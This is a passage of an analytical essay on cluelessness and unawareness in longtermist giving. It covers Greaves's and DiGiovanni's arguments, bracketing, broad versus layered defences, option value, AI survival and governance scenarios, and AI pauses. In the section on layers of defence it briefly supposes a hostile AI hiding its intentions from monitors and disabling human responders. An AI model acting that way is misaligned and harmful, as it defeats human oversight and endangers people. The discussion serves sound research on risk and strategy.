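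These effects do not fade over time, and they are unlikely to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects were each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total would be about 80 units from zero on average. Nobody can therefore know whether helping the old lady will make the world better in the end.

Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it isn't a problem for decision-making. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. The two stories should get the same probability, so they cancel out in the expected value, even though the actual effects will not cancel.

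This reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied everywhere. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, the probability that it is red is one half when you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth when you list ten colours. Greaves replies that the principle needs limits, and that the paired stories about the old lady clearly fall within them. In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

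Complex cluelessness means having some reasons to think that an act's unforeseeable effects would tend to be substantially better than those of the alternative, other reasons to think they would be substantially worse, and no principled way to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population for decades, and people disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few. Foreign funding for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it themselves. These arguments are not matched by equally strong opposite ones, so the donor cannot simply assume that they cancel out. The dispute over RLHF has the same structure, since the technique may have made AI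 easier to control but also hastened its arrival.

Greaves is tentative about what follows. She allows that a rational person may just have to settle on a probability and act on it. Her alternative is that the person has an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The person is then clueless about which of two acts is better when some probabilities in the set favour one act and some favour the other.

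### A donor who cannot list what matters

Unawareness is not having thought of a possibility that matters to a decision, or being able to describe it only in outline. A planner in 1900, for example, would not have thought of nuclear weapons. "AI takes over" is a possibility described only in outline. It covers both a civilisation that flourishes and one that tortures its enemies, so nobody can say how good or bad it is without filling in details.

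A donor might be deciding whether to support a campaign for large-scale solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. She can read studies of how geoengineering would affect temperature and rainfall over the next century. But if she cares about all future people, these effects matter much less than whether the campaign makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. That depends on whether countries would fight over who controls the geoengineering, how ecosystems would respond and which technologies people would come to rely on, and on factors she has never considered.

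Her unawareness is determinative if the possibilities missing from her analysis settle which option is better. Most unawareness is not determinative. Someone who takes a painkiller for a headache is also unaware of countless remote effects, but those don't change whether the headache goes away.

She cannot assume that the unknown benefits and harms balance. The history of technology gives her some reason to think that unforeseen harms tend to be larger than unforeseen benefits. But people may notice the risks of acting more readily than the risks of doing nothing, in which case objections to acting are overrepresented among the considerations she already knows. She has no principled way to weigh these reasons, so her unawareness leads to complex cluelessness.

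### The argument step by step

DiGiovanni's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Some of the decisive effects are unknown. An intervention's value to an impartial person depends on all its consequences, and these include possibilities that nobody has thought of or can describe in enough detail to evaluate.
2. Nobody has an unbiased sample of them. People discover the considerations that interest them, that their friends discuss or that their field rewards, so the known considerations may be a poor guide to the others.
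3. The overall value of any intervention is therefore severely imprecise. Many different estimates fit the evidence, and choosing one of them would be arbitrary. For any two interventions, some estimates favour one and some the other.
4. Impartial concern therefore does not rank interventions. To prefer one on these grounds, a person must have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every consequence, would give it a higher expected value.

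The last step resembles the maximality rule, which ranks one option above another only if it is better under every probability in the range. Mogensen used that rule in an earlier paper to argue that many rankings of charitable priorities conflict with reasonable ways of handling deep uncertainty (the abstract appears in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*). DiGiovanni adds that the range must cover what people are unaware of.

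DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, works through the case of AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they have the wrong goals. He divides the future into four outcomes, guesses how the research would change the probability of each, and multiplies by its value. In one pair of estimates, only the value of a future run by well-meaning humans differs:

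| Outcome | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value, optimistic about humans | Value, pessimistic about humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with its own goals colonises space | −2.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans colonise space | +1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans colonise space | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

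On the pessimistic estimate, the research prevents AI takeovers but makes the future worse, which is a failure of outcome robustness. A different pair of estimates tests implementation robustness. If the research lowers the probability of a takeover by half a percentage point, its net effect is +0.0005. If it instead raises the probability by half a percentage point, through complacency or faster AI progress, the net effect is −0.0045.

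DiGiovanni presents these figures as wild guesses, meant to show that the sign changes within ranges he considers reasonable. The result therefore depends on which estimates belong in the range. Asked about this in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), an online question-and-answer session, he said that nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities, and that he himself includes every estimate when choosing between them seems arbitrary. Two careful people could apply this test and get different ranges, and one range might contain only positive values. The width of the range is therefore also a matter of judgement, but that alone is no reason to replace the range with a single number.

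### Why a small new reason does not break the tie

Cluelessness differs from thinking that two options are equally good. If they were equal, the slightest extra reason would settle the choice. Suppose instead that a project's effect compared with doing nothing lies anywhere from −5 to +8 units, and a donor then learns of a further benefit of 0.1. The range becomes −4.9 to +8.1, which still includes zero, so the donor is as clueless as before. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The further benefit would have to exceed 5 units to make the project clearly better than doing nothing.

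One common defence of best guesses is that good forecasters beat chance on difficult political questions, so people's guesses about the far future may also be slightly better than chance, which would be enough to act on. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) accepts the forecasting record as weak evidence for such guesses. But he also points to evidence against them, such as biases in which ideas people come across, and sees no clear way to weigh the two.

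Stronger evidence could settle whether humanity's future is worth protecting without revealing its details. Suppose researchers discovered that civilisations likely to do more harm than good nearly always destroy themselves before they industrialise. Humanity's survival past that point would then be good evidence that its future is worth protecting, whatever else remained unknown. Nobody has found such evidence, and it would not show which interventions protect that future.

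Insensitivity to mild sweetening can lead people to give up money for nothing. Suppose someone can't rank A and B, even if A comes with an extra dollar. They may swap A and the dollar for B, since neither is better, and later swap B for A alone. Each swap seems permissible, but after both they have A without the dollar. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes people should make each choice without regard to earlier ones, which he finds much less plausible than his own premises. If people can take earlier choices into account, someone who remembers the first swap can refuse the second.

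### Unknown effects as ordinary missing information

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that effects on the far future should dominate many decisions. They accept that our models of the future are coarse and leave out important possibilities. But a decision can be rational even if more information would have changed it. Taking an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain is a good choice even if the day turns out dry. Greaves and MacAskill think failing to consider a possibility is no different in this respect from not knowing which possibility is true.

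DiGiovanni thinks the geoengineering donor's choice differs from the choice to carry an umbrella. The person with the umbrella can describe both outcomes and say how much they mind getting wet. The donor cannot describe some of the outcomes, so she has nothing definite to trade off.

Yet people often make good decisions with coarse descriptions. Someone choosing a career cannot picture most of what it will involve, but few would conclude that they have no reason to choose one over another. DiGiovanni agrees that everyday choices differ from comparisons of long-run effects in degree. In his view, a description is too coarse when the choice depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the details, and everyday choices usually don't depend on such decisions. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear when a description becomes too coarse. That weakens DiGiovanni's claim that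 every comparison of long-run effects relies on descriptions that are too coarse, but someone defending a particular intervention still has to show that their comparison does not.

Greaves and MacAskill also suggest a way to include the unknown in the calculation, which is to add a catch-all state that stands for everything the donor has not thought of, with its own probability and value. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that the future is one she has listed, and that in those futures the campaign does 10 units of good on average. If the catch-all has a probability of 20% and the campaign's average effect there is *v*, then:

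Expected value of the campaign: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × *v*) = 8 + 0.2*v*

The campaign is worth supporting if *v* is above −40. This threshold is useful if she can rule out lower values. But if *v* could be anywhere from −100 to +100, the expected value ranges from −12 to +28. She knows from the catch-all state that the decision depends on *v*, but she still needs an estimate of it.

A natural choice is to set *v* to zero, on the grounds that unknown harms and benefits are equally likely. DiGiovanni replies that discovering a new consideration should change what we expect of those still undiscovered, so harms and benefits would no longer be equally likely. This does not fully answer the case for zero, because a person can expect a coin to be fair today while knowing that a run of heads tomorrow would change their mind. His stronger argument is that we already have reasons to expect an imbalance,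 some suggesting more harm and others more benefit.

A commenter, Robi Rahman, welcomed this as good news, because people can use information about a bias's direction to correct for it. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions and that the right correction is ambiguous. A question in *AMA*, posted on behalf of the AI model Claude, added that any reason to expect an imbalance is one that somebody has thought of, so people can weigh it like any other, and it may justify only a limited range for *v*. In the donor's case, a range from −30 to +30 would be narrow enough to support the campaign.

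Greaves and MacAskill's boldest reply is to doubt that any reasonable set of credences includes even one probability function on which work to reduce AI risk saves as little as one life per $100,000 in expectation. With so many future lives at stake, even a tiny reduction in risk would save more than that. But an equally small increase would lose as many, so their claim holds only if the work lowers risk on balance under every reasonable estimate. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates the potential for backfire. Karnofsky's odds for a single project, 51 to 49 at best, support DiGiovanni to some extent, because they make it hard to exclude every estimate slightly below 50%. Greaves and MacAskill's claim is easier to defend for AI risk work as a whole, where independent mistakes partly cancel out.

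### Learning from past surprises

The unforeseen effects of past interventions may be a guide to the unknown effects of similar interventions today. The writer Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who could not have predicted computers or nuclear weapons but might have guessed that peace, wisdom and cooperative institutions would be valuable. If those goals turned out well despite everything the altruist did not know, they may be good choices today.

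One difficulty is that nobody knows how history would have gone otherwise. A more stable and prosperous society also made factory farming possible, so even whether these goals have done good so far depends partly on how much animals matter. A bigger difficulty is that two centuries of results on one planet may be weak evidence about a future with digital minds and space colonisation. DiGiovanni accepts that a good enough theory could in principle overcome this, but suspects it would have to account for far more factors than anyone could manage.

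Greaves and MacAskill offer a less encouraging precedent. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without realising how valuable science would become. A participant in *AMA* added the example of gunpowder. Alchemists discovered it while trying to make an elixir of eternal life, and they could not have assigned a sensible probability to modern warfare.

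These cases show that people can miss what matters most, but critics want stronger examples. In *AMA*, Ben West asked for the clearest example of a consideration that changed the sign of an intervention under complex cluelessness. For an example to qualify, people should have been confident that the intervention was good before they learned of the consideration, and confident that it was bad afterwards. Saving a child who grows up to be Hitler does not count, because it is a case of simple cluelessness.

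DiGiovanni gave the example of campaigns to persuade people to eat less beef. Many animal advocates probably thought these were clearly good until they realised that people might eat chicken or fish instead. Replacing the meat from one cow means killing many of these much smaller animals. He also argued that West's standard was too strict. People who work on the far future are usually very uncertain, so a change from "probably good" to "probably bad" should also count as evidence that the first judgement was fragile.

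West was not persuaded. He thought advocates had misjudged risks they knew about. He had come across the problem of smaller animals in a 2007 post, and the idea that warnings about a danger can attract people to it had a name by 2011. He also recalled that effective altruists used to expect to discover new crucial considerations often, whereas their discussions today seem mostly like more precise versions of those in 2016.

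DiGiovanni replied that people knew of these dangers only in outline and gave them too little weight because they didn't see how the harm would happen. That fits his definition of unawareness, but it also makes the definition very easy to satisfy, since almost any misjudged risk involves some detail that people failed to picture. If the main problem is misjudgement, better estimates can reduce it. West's evidence also has a weakness, because a small community may stop finding new considerations long before it has found them all. As the participant who raised gunpowder pointed out, a movement this young has had little time to see its long-run mistakes.

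### Conclusions short of "anything goes"

In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for critiques of the argument. Aldred (2026), in *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, reports that it drew 76 essays and that the judges withheld the top prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their decision is weak evidence that the argument is sound. But two of the winning essays suggest that the argument's conclusion is too sweeping.

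One of them observes that an option can be worse than a lottery over other options even when it is not worse than any of them individually. For example, of the foundation's three programmes, the AI slowdown was not the best at any value of *p*, the probability of AI arriving soon on today's architecture, but maximality still permitted it. Suppose the foundation used a random draw with a 65% chance of funding the research and a 35% chance of funding resilience. This lottery has an expected value of 1.04 points at *p* = 0.1 and 2.11 at *p* = 0.4, compared with 1.0 and 2.0 for the slowdown. The lottery also has the higher expected value at every *p* in between, so the foundation has a reason to prefer it to the slowdown.

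This would refute the claim that no preference is ever justified, if people can identify such options in real life. It is less helpful for choosing among the remaining options. One judge pointed out that the best option on one reasonable estimate may look terrible on another.

In his winning essay, Magnus Vinding proposes that preferences should come in degrees. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Compared with doing nothing, a project with a range from −5 to +8 scores 1.5/6.5, or 0.23. A project with a range from −1 to +9 scores 4/5, or 0.8, so the case for it is much stronger even though both ranges include zero. The formula avoids the odd result that one extreme estimate can turn a clear preference into no preference. But it requires each range to have definite ends, and a judge doubted that anyone's beliefs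 about the far future are that definite.

### Setting aside what one cannot weigh

Sylvester Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing as a way to make decisions despite complex cluelessness. A person sets aside the effects they are clueless about and decides based on the rest. Suppose a health programme would give people alive today 30 units of benefit, while its effect on later generations could be anywhere from −1,000 to +1,000. The total could be positive or negative, so impartial expected value can't determine whether the programme is worthwhile. Bracketing leaves later generations out of the comparison, so the 30 units decide in favour of the programme.

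Bracketing treats the unknown effects as providing no reason for or against the programme, whereas setting them to zero claims that they balance. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a separate effect. Suppose the programme also shifts trade between two regions in the next century. One region would gain at the other's expense, and their combined loss would be 40 units, but nobody can tell which region would gain.

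| Group | Effect of the programme | Is the sign known? |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | +30 | Yes |
| Region 1 | −100 to +100 | No |
| Region 2 | −140 to +60 | No |
| Both regions together | −40 | Yes |
| Later generations | −1,000 to +1,000 | No |

Bottom-up bracketing evaluates each group separately and keeps only those for which the sign of the effect is known. This excludes both regions, so it recommends the programme. Top-down bracketing uses the largest combination of groups whose total effect has a known sign. Here that is people alive today plus both regions, with a total of −10, so top-down bracketing rejects the programme.

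One essay in the competition defends the bottom-up version with individual people as the groups, because individuals are the ones who benefit or suffer. Even this version may not give clear guidance, as one judge noted that giving to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, leaving us clueless about the balance. Another judge suspected that the result depends on how we match people across different possible futures. If there is no privileged way to divide up the effects, bracketing brings back the arbitrary choices it was meant to avoid.

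### What this would mean for a donor

If bracketing works, it gives nearer-term causes an advantage. Comparing pandemic prevention with global health charities would then give a result like the one under Kruus's strong form of axiological cluelessness, where the charities saved life-years at far lower cost.

Work on AI risk might do better, because many experts expect the danger within the lifetimes of people now alive. Reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of today's eight billion people, or 400,000 life-years at 50 years each. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of achieving this and a 40% chance of raising the risk by the same amount. Its expected benefit is 80,000 life-years, so if it costs $8 million, it matches the best health charities, which save a life-year for about $100. If the chances are 51% and 49%, it matches them only if it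 costs $800,000. But a donor who is clueless even about whether the project raises or lowers the risk over the next few decades would have to set this benefit aside as well.

Nearer-term causes can also involve cluelessness. A welfare reform for chickens might raise the price of meat and lead people to eat more farmed fish. If the benefit to chickens and the harm to fish are both hard to estimate, a donor who brackets out the far future will still be unsure whether the reform does more good than harm.

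What a donor should do thus depends on which part of the argument they reject, if any. DiGiovanni describes several possibilities:

| Donor's view | What follows for their choice |
|---|---|
| It is legitimate to set aside effects one is clueless about | Nearer-term causes arguably come first |
| It is legitimate to act on a best guess about all consequences | Look for interventions that still seem best after considering as many strange possibilities as one can |
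| Some cautious options, such as saving money until more is known, escape the problem | Choose these over popular interventions that rely on arbitrary judgements |
| The argument succeeds | Impartial concern for consequences gives no ranking, so other values have to decide |

Someone who accepts the argument in full can still hold that values such as honesty and compassion matter. *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (Di Giovanni, 2025) extends bracketing from effects to moral views. A person sets aside the views that give no guidance and follows those that do. A donor who feels a special duty to protect people alive today could still choose to work on pandemics or AI, but could not defend the choice by citing the trillions of people who might live later.

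## Broad, layered and option-preserving strategies

A donor who thinks some interventions are better than others, despite considerations nobody has thought of, must still choose what to fund. People who worry about surprises usually recommend broad work that could help in many ways, several layers of defence, or actions that keep options open. All three can fail in ordinary circumstances, even though they sound robust almost by definition.

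### Broad and targeted interventions

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, distinguishes two ways of influencing the long run. Targeted interventions aim at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Broad interventions, such as better education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Many options fall in between, for instance teaching children to be good stewards of the future.

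The usual argument for broad work is historical, and the Effective Altruism Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* collects several versions of it. Beckstead imagines a reader in 1500 who learns from a novel that people will one day have telephones and wants them to use the invention well. Drafting telephone designs would be pointless, but becoming a teacher or defending science against its political and religious enemies might help. The writer Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman of the same period who wants to save humanity from destruction and so spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. The Englishman would have done more good by contributing to science or economic growth, which eventually produced vaccines and space programmes.

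However, these people had no real target. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since the mid-20th century, so targeted work should achieve much more now than it could have in earlier centuries. Targeted work already has one success. Beckstead notes that astronomers have located the vast majority of large near-Earth asteroids, which has substantially reduced the risk from them. The historical argument also includes vaccines among the results of scientific progress but omits nuclear weapons.

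Beckstead roughly estimates how large the ripple effects of ordinary progress could be. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war between major nuclear powers in the next 100 years, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that a major nuclear war kills everyone. If faster development took humanity through this period in 99 years, the chance of war would fall from 1% to 0.99%.

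Reduction in extinction risk: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100 million

If civilisation could otherwise last 10 billion years, this adds 100 years to its expected lifetime. Beckstead is open to another calculation showing a loss of 100 years instead, but he thinks the effects are unlikely to cancel out. But a large effect that could be good or bad is what makes donors clueless. Faster progress might shorten a dangerous period, or it might bring engineered pathogens and powerful AI before anyone is ready for them.

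Targeted work can therefore be more robust in one respect. Beckstead thinks reducing existential risk is attractive partly because it does not require much knowledge of the distant future. The weakness of targeted work is that the donor has to identify the right danger. Beckstead leaves open whether the best interventions are broad or targeted. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise do not firmly conclude whether there are many ways to improve the far future or only a few.

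### Many steps or many paths

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "broad", which can describe an intervention with many causal steps or one with many causal paths. Distributing bednets has few of either, since people receive a net, hang it up and avoid mosquito bites. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk in many ways, each involving a long series of events. Some writers call interventions with many steps "indirect" and use "broad" only for those with many paths.

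The two features have opposite effects on reliability. Suppose each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| Intervention | Chance that at least one path works |
|---|---|
| One path of two steps | 64% |
| One path of five steps | 33% |
| Three separate paths of five steps | 70% |
| Three paths of five steps that share their first step | 64% |
| Three separate paths of two steps | 95% |

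A strategy is more likely to succeed if it has more paths and each path has fewer steps. Three long paths do only slightly better than a single short one, and the advantage disappears if they all begin with the same step. The calculation also overrates long paths, because it ignores the chance that one of them ends in harm.

A donor who wants robustness should therefore look for interventions that can reduce risk in several ways, each requiring few steps. Securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, is a good example because the same security measures can stop criminals, foreign spies and perhaps the system itself from copying them.

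### Whether broad work is too slow and too diluted

Ord's second objection is that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times as much money as targeted work. Suppose the ratio is 20,000 to 1 and that, within each kind of work, every doubling of the budget does the same amount of good. An extra dollar then does more good in broad work only if doubling the broad budget would achieve over 20,000 times as much as doubling the targeted one. It might well achieve more, since it would double spending on schools, science and diplomacy, but 20,000 times as much seems unlikely. The objection is weaker for a donor who funds a neglected area of broad work, such as training officials to handle unfamiliar risks.

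Short AI timelines make the problem worse. Suppose a school programme would do five times as much good as a targeted project if it had 20 years to take effect, but no good if decisive AI systems arrived sooner. The programme is the better choice only if the chance of having 20 years is above 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median date for their milestone was 2050, would probably put the chance well above 20%, while someone who shares the AI Futures Project's forecasts would probably put it below.

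Broad work does not have to be slow. In Beckstead's talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), the broad option is to improve humanity's capacity to deal with many possible challenges. Better schools would do this over decades, but a government office that can test new AI models, or a plan for emergencies of any kind, might do some of it within a year or two.

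### Layers of defence

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg proposed in 2020 that defences against extinction should have three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from spreading across the world, and resilience keeps some people alive if it spreads anyway. For an engineered pandemic, the layers might be DNA screening, rapid vaccine production, and refuges stocked with food.

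The appeal of layers is that their failure rates multiply. If three independent layers each fail 20% of the time, the chance that all of them fail is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a shared cause that makes all three fail at once, such as the collapse of the government that runs them.

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.008) = 5.8%

The shared cause now accounts for almost nine-tenths of the risk, which changes what is worth funding.

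| Improvement | Total failure without a shared cause | Total failure with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Halve the failure rate of one layer | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Add a similar fourth layer that the shared cause also defeats | 0.16% | 5.2% |
| Halve the probability of the shared cause | does not apply | 3.3% |
| Add a fourth layer that the shared cause does not affect | does not apply | 1.2% |

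The fourth layer in the last row is worth much more than the one two rows above it because it fails for different reasons from the other layers, even though it is no more reliable in ordinary conditions. A donor could therefore add more protection by funding a modest refuge in another country, with its own supplies and staff, than by funding an excellent programme run by the same agency as everything else.

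Layered defences probably offer less protection against AI than against pandemics, because a capable AI system with hostile goals, unlike a virus, could look for weaknesses in every layer. It might hide its intentions from monitors, disable the people who respond and then pursue the survivors. Food reserves help if soot blocks the sun, but they would not save people from an AI system that was trying to kill them.

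### Keeping options open

Option value gives another reason to avoid commitments today. If people know more later, they can make better choices, provided those choices are still open. Suppose a society can adopt a technology that it could never give up, with a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Adopting it now has an expected value of 2 units.

The alternative is to leave the decision to successors, who judge correctly with probability *r* whatever the truth is. If they reject the technology, the value is zero.

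Value of waiting: (0.6 × *r* × 10) − (0.4 × (1 − *r*) × 10) = 10*r* − 4

If the successors had perfect judgement, waiting would be worth 6 units. It would be worth 5 at *r* = 0.9 and only 2 at *r* = 0.6, the same as adopting the technology at once. Waiting is therefore better only if the successors will judge correctly more than 60% of the time.

This condition matters for the claim that preventing extinction preserves option value. According to this argument, extinction is irreversible, while survivors who find the future bad can still change it, so even people who doubt the value of survival should want humanity to continue for now. But option value is weakest in the worst futures, because a future is most likely to be terrible when the people in charge, who would hold the options, are cruel or indifferent. Their victims might include animals or digital minds with no say in what happens.

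A weaker version of the argument still holds. Beckstead observes that future people can usually solve any problem that we could solve for them, with two exceptions. Their values may have changed so much that they no longer see a problem, or some standard may be so entrenched that changing it would take too much effort. The QWERTY keyboard layout is a harmless example, and the United States Constitution is a more serious one. So the options most worth protecting are people's abilities to change their values and political institutions, including the ability to remove a government.

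Option value also requires that the act really keeps the choice open. Suppose that while a careful society waits, a careless rival may adopt the technology first, causing an average loss of 5 units. If the successors judge correctly 90% of the time and *w* is the chance that the choice stays open for them, then:

Value of waiting: 5*w* − 5(1 − *w*) = 10*w* − 5

Waiting is now better than adopting the technology immediately only if *w* is above 0.7. Measures that keep one option open can also close others. For example, a government with enough surveillance to enforce a ban on dangerous technology might use that surveillance against the opposition, and voters could lose the chance to reconsider.

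### Four ways to survive powerful AI

To see which interventions depend on a single view of the future, a donor can compare them across different accounts of how AI might turn out. Two of the philosophers behind the argument of the doomed climber provide one set of accounts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might last for the next few thousand years without AI destroying it or taking away people's ability to make meaningful choices:

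- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity needs only one of these to hold, so they work like layers of defence. The chance that all four fail again depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this by estimating how likely each layer is to work if the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing on that assumption, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. If the first has a 50% chance of failing and each of the others has an 80% chance, it rises to about 26%.

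Cappelen and colleagues regard the challenges to the four stories as structurally independent. A technical plateau is less likely because of the money and talent going into AI, and because AI may improve itself. A ban requires the whole world to agree even though each country and company wants the benefits. Alignment is difficult because AI systems and people may compete for resources, and because people plan to control AI. Oversight needs safety mechanisms that become more reliable without limit as AI becomes more powerful. But different challenges can have a common cause. A race between companies, for example, would make a ban harder to agree on and leave less time for alignment and oversight.

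Each story also calls for a different response, and some of the responses conflict. People who hope for a ban should be ready to use AI accidents to win support for it, while people who rely on oversight should try very hard to prevent accidents. Alignment may call for cooperating with AI systems so that they are happy to live alongside us, but this may be harder if the systems know that people are watching for a reason to shut them down. The benefits of funding all four stories equally would therefore not simply add up. A technical plateau requires almost no action, so a donor can ignore it when choosing between AI programmes, except as a reason to keep some money for reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

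### Four ways to govern it

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare political responses to AI instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting the development of the most advanced AI. In their first scenario, countries build and eventually use an "Off Switch", which is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development on demand. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In the third, Light-Touch, private development continues with little regulation. In the fourth, Threat of Sabotage, progress is slow because countries threaten to disrupt each other's projects.

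| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Bad values or regimes made permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, Off Switch and Halt is at least as safe as every other scenario on each of the four dangers, so no weighting of them would put another scenario ahead. That result would be unusually robust if the ratings were reliable, but they are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. The ratings also describe how dangerous each scenario would be if it came about, whereas a donor can only make a scenario slightly more likely. Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation as a drawback of the scenario they prefer.

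A safer use of the scenarios is to ask which interventions would be valuable in several of them. Barnett and Scher identify some research that would help on many paths, such as forecasting what AI models will be able to do, tracking the supply of AI chips and finding out whether governments can control AI through its computing power. The table gives rough judgements about where each of several other interventions would help most.

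| Intervention | Survival story it supports | Governance scenarios in which it helps | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting AI abilities and tracking chips | Cultural plateau, oversight | All four | Governments may ignore the results |
| Securing model weights | Cultural plateau, oversight | All except Threat of Sabotage | Very strong security could upset a balance that depends on sabotage |
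| Research on giving AI good goals | Alignment | Any in which somebody builds extremely powerful AI | Some of it may speed up AI |
| Tools for checking compliance with a treaty | Cultural plateau | Off Switch and Halt, and as a way out of the others | Worth little if no major power wants a treaty |
| Extending the US lead in AI | None directly | US National Project | May provoke a race or a war |
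| Pandemic defence and food reserves | None directly | Any in which misuse or war is the main danger | Little help against hostile AI |

Forecasting and security help in the most scenarios, and extending the US lead helps in only one. But ranking interventions by this count treats the scenarios as equally likely, as some forms of satisficing implicitly do. An intervention that helps a little in every scenario can be worth less than one that helps a lot in the most probable scenario. Stronger security also isn't always better, because Threat of Sabotage requires defences strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing AI models, yet weak enough for rival governments to see and disrupt each other's work.

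The Off Switch is the clearest attempt to preserve options. Barnett and Scher argue that people who disagree about whether to halt AI should still agree that humanity ought to be able to halt it. The monitoring would also help against terrorism and instability. As with any other option, though, governments must use the switch wisely, and building it must not give one of them lasting control over everyone else. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of permanent bad regimes as medium even in the scenario they favour, which suggests that lasting control is a real risk.

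### Pauses: buying time or moving development elsewhere

A pause in AI development is the hardest intervention to classify. Its supporters say it buys time for safety research and for society to adapt. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that development might have to slow so that society could harden against new AI abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that prevention can keep up.

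The main objection to pausing is that development moves to whoever does not pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone stopped. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives the example of a company that considers itself careful, which might expect an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly but only 60% if a competitor does. To that company, stopping while others continue seems to make the world more dangerous.

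With the same figures, the result depends heavily on what competitors do. Suppose a pause that everyone joined would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%, and let *c* be the probability that competitors follow the first company to pause.

Chance of a good outcome after stopping: 0.9*c* + 0.6(1 − *c*) = 0.6 + 0.3*c*

This exceeds 80% only if *c* is above two-thirds. However, the pause could be temporary. If the company could resume after a few months without losing much ground, it would lose far less by trying a pause, and a lower *c* would be enough. Another weakness of the argument is that every company can see itself as the careful one. If they all reason this way, they will all keep racing, even though each says it wants to avoid a race.

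Between countries, the argument depends on the size of the lead. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He rejects stopping or pausing as "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI could bring great benefits and that it can be built safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself. He also complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely or says whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

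Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead, it probably needs an international agreement. He wants American companies to pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that they are serious, while the government negotiates. If China seems determined to race regardless, he thinks the companies should resume research as slowly as they can without losing.

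This plan is adaptive because it sets out in advance what to do if the first move fails. Its success still depends on people recognising the failure in time. A company that had dismissed its research teams or lost its investors might not be able to resume. A government under pressure from industry might declare after a month that the talks had failed.

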